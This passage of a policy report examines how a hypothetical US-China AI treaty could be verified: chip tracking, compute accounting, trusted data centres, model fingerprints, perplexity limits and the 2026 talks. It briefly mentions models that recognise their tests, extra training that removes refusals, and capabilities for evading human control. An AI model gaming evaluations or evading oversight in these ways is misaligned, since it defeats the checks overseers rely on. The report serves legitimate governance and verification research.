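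The objection about private companies is weaker. Companies also run many nuclear plants, and the IAEA makes each state responsible for the operators on its territory. AI companies may be richer and more politically powerful than most of those operators, but they are also subject to national law.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, but Baker points out that governments have accepted surprising intrusions before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Under one set of arrangements, teams of 30 monitors lived and worked beside missile assembly plants in the other country. They checked every object leaving the site that was large enough to hold a banned missile, but did not enter the factories. Measuring a missile reveals little about how to build one, whereas examining an AI model closely may give away the model itself. Baker recognises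 this problem and lists developing inspection methods that protect secrets as one of two essential preparations.

States can also prepare by building a limited verification system early, with powers they can expand quickly when they want to. This is also the best available way to deal with how fast AI changes, though the IAEA's history suggests it would be difficult. Governments took about six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on the Additional Protocol, and decades later many states have still not accepted one. An AI treaty would need a way to update its technical rules without renegotiating the whole agreement each time.

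Cost is unlikely to prevent verification of an AI treaty. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, less than twice what Britain budgeted for its AI institute in 2025. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections, if the rules covered only large-scale training.

Baker's argument has a gap, however, because the nuclear systems that coped with these difficulties were not all the same system. The IAEA monitors civilian plants in almost every country, while American and Soviet inspectors checked closely guarded weapons in just two. An AI treaty between rivals might have to handle commercial secrets, military secrets and undeclared sites all at once.

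The IAEA applies its full system of safeguards to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, a fact also missing from the usual analogy with AI. In the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, it applies safeguards under voluntary agreements. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency vouches only for material in selected facilities in those five countries. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect countries without frontier models closely and the two leading AI powers hardly at all.

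The treaties in which Washington and Moscow inspected each other are therefore a closer match for an agreement between the United States and China. Both sides had secrets to protect but stood to gain from an agreement, and each could withdraw its consent if the other cheated. Hatz cites a similar argument from a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, that even the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Twenty years earlier, the Soviet Union had rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology because it saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. China could well object to an AI inspectorate designed in Washington for the same reason.

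## Proposals for verifying an AI agreement between states

No treaty between the United States and China limits AI, so researchers who study verification work with hypothetical agreements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a strict one, in which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research until developers could build superintelligence safely. Baker and colleagues also consider milder rules, such as requiring that frontier models be tested before wide deployment for their ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. Both proposals rely heavily on monitoring chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them.

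### One clause, four claims

Suppose the two countries agree that neither will deploy a model above limit X until the model has passed a set of agreed tests. Let X be 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication during training. A government that wanted to know whether the other side was keeping this promise would have to establish four things:

1. The other side has declared all the chips that could train or run such a model.
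2. The model that testers examined is the one in use.
3. The tests measure what they are supposed to measure.
4. Somebody has the authority to judge whether a breach has occurred.

The clause fails if any of these claims is false, and evidence for one rarely supports another. The experience of the national institutes is mainly relevant to whether the tests are valid.

A treaty clause might be poorly chosen even if inspectors could verify compliance with it perfectly. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model took fewer than X operations to train does not show that models below X are safe. Someone has to assess the safety of those models separately, and treaty inspectors would not be the right people to do it.

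### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips through the supply chain rather than relying on detecting secret data centres. Only a few companies can make such chips, so inspectors could start counting them there. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so no single site has to stand out. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

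Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. The main expenses would be staff time and travel, but the inspections would bring foreigners into the buildings where companies keep their most valuable models.

A chip could instead show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server, and several servers can narrow the area further. This method needs no visits and reveals only a chip's rough location. But each chip has to sign its replies with a secret key, and the method fails if somebody extracts the key. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

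Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had already built optional software that estimates a chip's location from such delays. China might not trust the software, because the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make chips easier to track by concentrating them in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the best Nvidia chips they could buy under licence while they tried to build their own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent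 thought they were probably many years behind, but an inspectorate that counted only chips from Nvidia's suppliers would still miss the Chinese ones, so China would have to open its chip factories to inspectors as well as its data centres.

Counting the chips a state declares cannot show that it has declared them all, as the IAEA learned with nuclear material in Iraq. Governments would still need their intelligence agencies to look for undeclared chips.

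### Accounting for what the chips did

A data centre can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Verifiers therefore also need "compute accounting", which resembles the IAEA's material balance. The data centre keeps a register of the work its chips do. Verifiers check that the entries are accurate, and then that they account for nearly all the computing the chips could have done in that period.

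Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that in practice. In 100 days they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the limit. If 5% of those operations are missing from the register, they are far too few to train a model above the limit. In a country with a million such chips, however, 5% is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is more than enough. The countries with the most chips would therefore have to keep the most precise accounts.

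The 40% in this example is uncertain. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers have yet to work out how to estimate how efficiently a given set of chips could do a given job.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check a state's declarations, which they call layers. Three use equipment and three use people.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main cost | Secrecy problem |
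|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of what it runs | Some versions are common, but not ones that could withstand a state | Replacing insecure chips | The features see everything the chip does, and both sides must trust the maker |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs design and testing | Fitting the devices, and for the strongest versions redesigning hardware near the chip | The copied data could reveal the model |
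| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, for example, while secured chips repeat samples of the declared work | Technical problems unsolved | Sensors and a separate secure computing cluster | Repeating the work requires the state's code and data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches through a protected channel | Could start soon | Staff, and protection for those who report | A report could disclose more than the breach |
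| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | Staff | Employees know trade and military secrets |
| National intelligence | Each state's agencies collect and analyse information | Already in use | Largely part of existing budgets | States will not reveal their sources, so others cannot check the claim |

Verification by equipment could eventually have much smaller margins of error than verification by people, but it is less ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around the chip features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, which is encouraging, but turning those solutions into devices that can withstand attack by a foreign intelligence service would take much more work.

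Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a breach when more people know about it. If 200 employees know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 employees, it falls to 18%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government would pick loyal staff and frighten them. Whistleblowing would also become less reliable if AI systems did more of the work of building AI, because fewer people would need to know about a breach.

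Using several layers of verification helps as long as they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a breach, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. Interviews and whistleblower programmes do not fail independently, since a small, loyal team would defeat both.

One of the two devices Scher and Thiergart particularly favour is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, takes snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

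The other idea is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not easily join a large training run. A thousand words of text take up about 6 kilobytes, whereas the updates that chips exchange while training a trillion-parameter model can total 2 terabytes each time. This is one of the cheaper ideas because it needs only minor changes to existing technology, and it protects secrets well because inspectors never see any code. It would become less reliable if developers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

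Baker and colleagues warn that verification could do harm by exposing secrets, slowing innovation and concentrating information and power. They propose limiting it to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt universities and most companies.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Someone checking a register has to repeat part of the recorded work without stealing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by researchers from more than 20 organisations, including Oxford, Harvard and Stanford, proposes a data centre that both sides trust and verification hardware.

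Such a scheme could use digital fingerprints, short numbers computed from files. A fingerprint does not disclose a file's contents, but it changes if anyone alters them. While the monitored data centre runs a job, the hardware records fingerprints of the code, the data and the results. Verifiers later choose some jobs at random, and the state sends the full files for those jobs to the trusted data centre. Computers there compare the files with the fingerprints, repeat the work and report only whether the results match. If 1% of the recorded jobs were false, checking 300 at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time.

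The trusted data centre could be small, because repeating a thousandth of the work would take roughly a thousandth of the computing power. More of the expense would come from installing hardware at every monitored site and guarding the trusted centre, which would at times hold a rival's best model.

Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and nobody appears to have built a data centre that the United States and China would both accept. Each would suspect chips that the other supplied. They could scan a chip and compare it with its published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem too. Checking a computation by repeating it is also difficult, because AI chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation. Unless the parties agree in advance how large a difference to tolerate, an honest state could be accused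 of cheating.

China is more likely to accept verification methods that Chinese researchers helped to design. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by Chinese and Western authors, distinguishes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

Inspections, audits and interviews are best classed as oversight. They are available now and cost relatively little, but they reveal a great deal to visitors. Fingerprints and repeated calculations are closer to proof. In principle they reveal only whether a claim is true, but they need much more research. Chip features, monitoring devices and trusted data centres are infrastructure, which takes the most money and time to install and may require one side to trust equipment the other has made.

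The approaches have to support one another. A record can't be trusted if someone has tampered with the device that made it, so people have to inspect the device. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need testing that involves officials and companies. They also want the two countries to develop verification methods in ways both can trust, which would be useful even without a treaty.

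### Is the tested model the one in use?

Fingerprints could also show whether a state has deployed the model that testers examined, if both copies ran in the sealed computing environments that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Some Nvidia chips already offer a basic version, called confidential computing, so a trial need not cost much. However, it would provide little evidence of security against a determined state.

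The comparison works only for copies that verifiers know about, and a popular model may run in dozens of data centres. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose strong security to keep the weights from leaving monitored sites. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, so a treaty would have to require the tests before the developer publishes it.

Companies also change their models constantly. Any alteration completely changes a model's fingerprint, so inspectors cannot use it to judge whether the model has become more dangerous. Requiring new tests after every change would make it hard for developers to fix bugs. The parties could exempt small changes, but they would have to define "small", and a modest amount of extra training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The treaty might exempt fixes that leave the weights unchanged and require a short set of tests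 for anything else.

The institutes have little experience with this problem, because they usually test what a company gives them.

### Are the tests valid?

The institutes know more than almost anyone else about the validity of tests, including how much a score can depend on the testers' choices. A treaty would have to set the instructions, tools and number of attempts before either side submitted a model.

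The agreement would also need a rule to account for chance in test results. Suppose a model passes if it completes a dangerous task in fewer than 20 of 100 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 15% would fail the test about one time in ten, and a model with a true rate of 25% would pass about as often. With 1,000 independent attempts and the same 20% threshold, both errors would be very rare. An institute that advises a developer can tolerate occasional errors, but under a treaty a false result could lead one nuclear power to accuse another of a violation.

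More attempts would not help if the model recognised the tests, which is a reason for the clause not to rely on test results alone.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that sharing approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities, such as discovering pathogens or evading human control, could be one of the most valuable results of American talks with China, because research on frontier safety is newer there. The two sides could start by sharing methods for less sensitive tests, since detailed tests of biological or cyber abilities might help an attacker. Such exchanges would improve the tests but would not help either country find the other's chips.

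### Perplexity as a limit

The number 10²⁶ would not stay meaningful for long because algorithms keep improving. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits that would use a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's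 reason, that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers show the model a passage and note the probability it gave to each word that actually came next (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

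If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

Measuring perplexity has advantages for a treaty. A computer can calculate it without anyone judging the model's answers, so two laboratories with the same model and text should get almost the same number. Testers do not have to get the best performance out of the model or ask it about weapons. Jared Kaplan and colleagues also described in 2020 how perplexity tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computing power in training.

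However, perplexity is an incomplete guide to danger because it misses much of what makes models capable. A limit on perplexity could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text.

It is also hard to use perplexity to express how far a model surpasses people, because models passed people on this measure years ago. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small models predicted the next word better than people did. Testers would also have to use passages that are new to every model and convert the scores to a common unit, because models divide text into different pieces.

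A perplexity score would therefore be easy to reproduce but weak evidence of danger. It might still help identify which models need the full tests. Under the example clause, these could be models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations or whose perplexity fell below an agreed level. Each criterion might catch models that the other missed, and neither would have to measure danger precisely. Developers could still add dangerous abilities in ways that meet neither criterion, so the parties would need to revise the list of criteria often.

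OpenAI addressed its proposal to companies. If a perplexity limit applied to states, inspectors would also have to find the chips and confirm that they had the right model.

### Should the institutes audit a treaty?

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving AI safety institutes much more responsibility, under a treaty that would require strict oversight of AI development above a threshold of computing power. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and management practices. A network of the institutes would oversee the audits and have the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

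The proposal uses existing organisations, which would save years of recruitment. Combining three kinds of audit is sensible, because a model that passes every test can still be dangerous if somebody steals it. The institutes could contribute a great deal to model audits. They have less of a public record of auditing a company's management or security, although they could hire people who do this work.

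The power to pause is much harder to justify from the institutes' record. The nuclear and chemical treaties mostly leave the final judgement to member states, while this network would both supervise the evidence and act on it. Its members are also parts of national governments, and China and the United States would probably not accept a vote by the other's institute to pause a domestic project.

No current member has agreed to treat another member's test results as binding. Authority over the models that developers submit also does not help anyone find a model that a government has hidden.

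A narrower version would use the institutes only as certified laboratories, as the OPCW uses chemical ones, and have a council of member states decide whether a breach had occurred. The council would be slower and more political than a network of experts, but governments are far more likely to accept its decision. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend that if a device could enforce a rule as well as check it, several parties should have to approve before anyone uses it to act against a state.

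| Claim in the example clause | Main methods | What the institutes' record adds |
|---|---|---|
| The state has declared all relevant chips | Supply-chain records, inspections, location checks, intelligence | Almost nothing |
| The tested model is the one in use | Fingerprints, sealed computing environments, control of copies | A little, from handling developers' models securely |
| The tests are valid | Threat models, elicitation, repeated trials, joint exercises | A great deal, including known weaknesses |
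| Somebody may judge a breach | A treaty body with rules for disputes | Almost nothing |

### Pilots

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked pilot programmes, among other things. They suggested that companies volunteer for pilots or that the institutes take part, and that NIST run a contest in which outsiders try to defeat the devices. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that some preparations must begin years ahead, including trusted data centres, chip tracking and better protection of model weights.

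Demand for such tools has since grown. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, leading figures at all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on them. But no government appears to have announced a trial of a complete verification system in a working frontier data centre. The available prototypes mostly test single parts, such as Nvidia's location software.

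Two allies could run a trial without waiting for China. One could train a small model in a monitored data centre while a team from the other tried to verify the register. A second team would try to deceive the first. Both teams would publish how often the deception succeeded but keep the details private. This would provide the first good evidence of error rates and costs. The trial would be more valuable if Chinese engineers helped to plan it, as Soviet seismologists did for the test ban.

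### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held new talks in September 2026, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails on AI. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the talks. Excluding export controls probably made agreement easier, but a deal on verification would have to cover chips.

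During Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the two countries agreed to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. This difference matters little for a dialogue, but a treaty would need a single definition of what it limits.

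Neither government has explained publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted this in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that this was still unexplained and that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. It also cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Even an imperfect channel could reduce that danger, but a channel would not verify anything, because each government decides what to report.

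On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). This item is closest to the example clause, and the institutes could help with it. China's public summary did not mention such assessment, so this may be only an American aim.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed that some minimum guardrails for AI would be good but did not discuss what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).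 The United States had tightened its chip restrictions again on 16 November.

Bessent also said that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. This is the most specific promise so far and would be among the hardest to verify. Counting chips would not show whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved an AI system's output, and the evidence would be inside the other country's military command systems.

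By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round of the dialogue had taken place. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

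If the two countries negotiate limits, they may leave out whatever is hardest to inspect. According to an article in War on the Rocks, nuclear negotiators in 1963 failed to agree on a comprehensive test ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification. The article describes monitoring the computing power used for training as the most straightforward check on AI. An agreement that followed the 1963 pattern might therefore cover training in large, known data centres and leave military uses for later.
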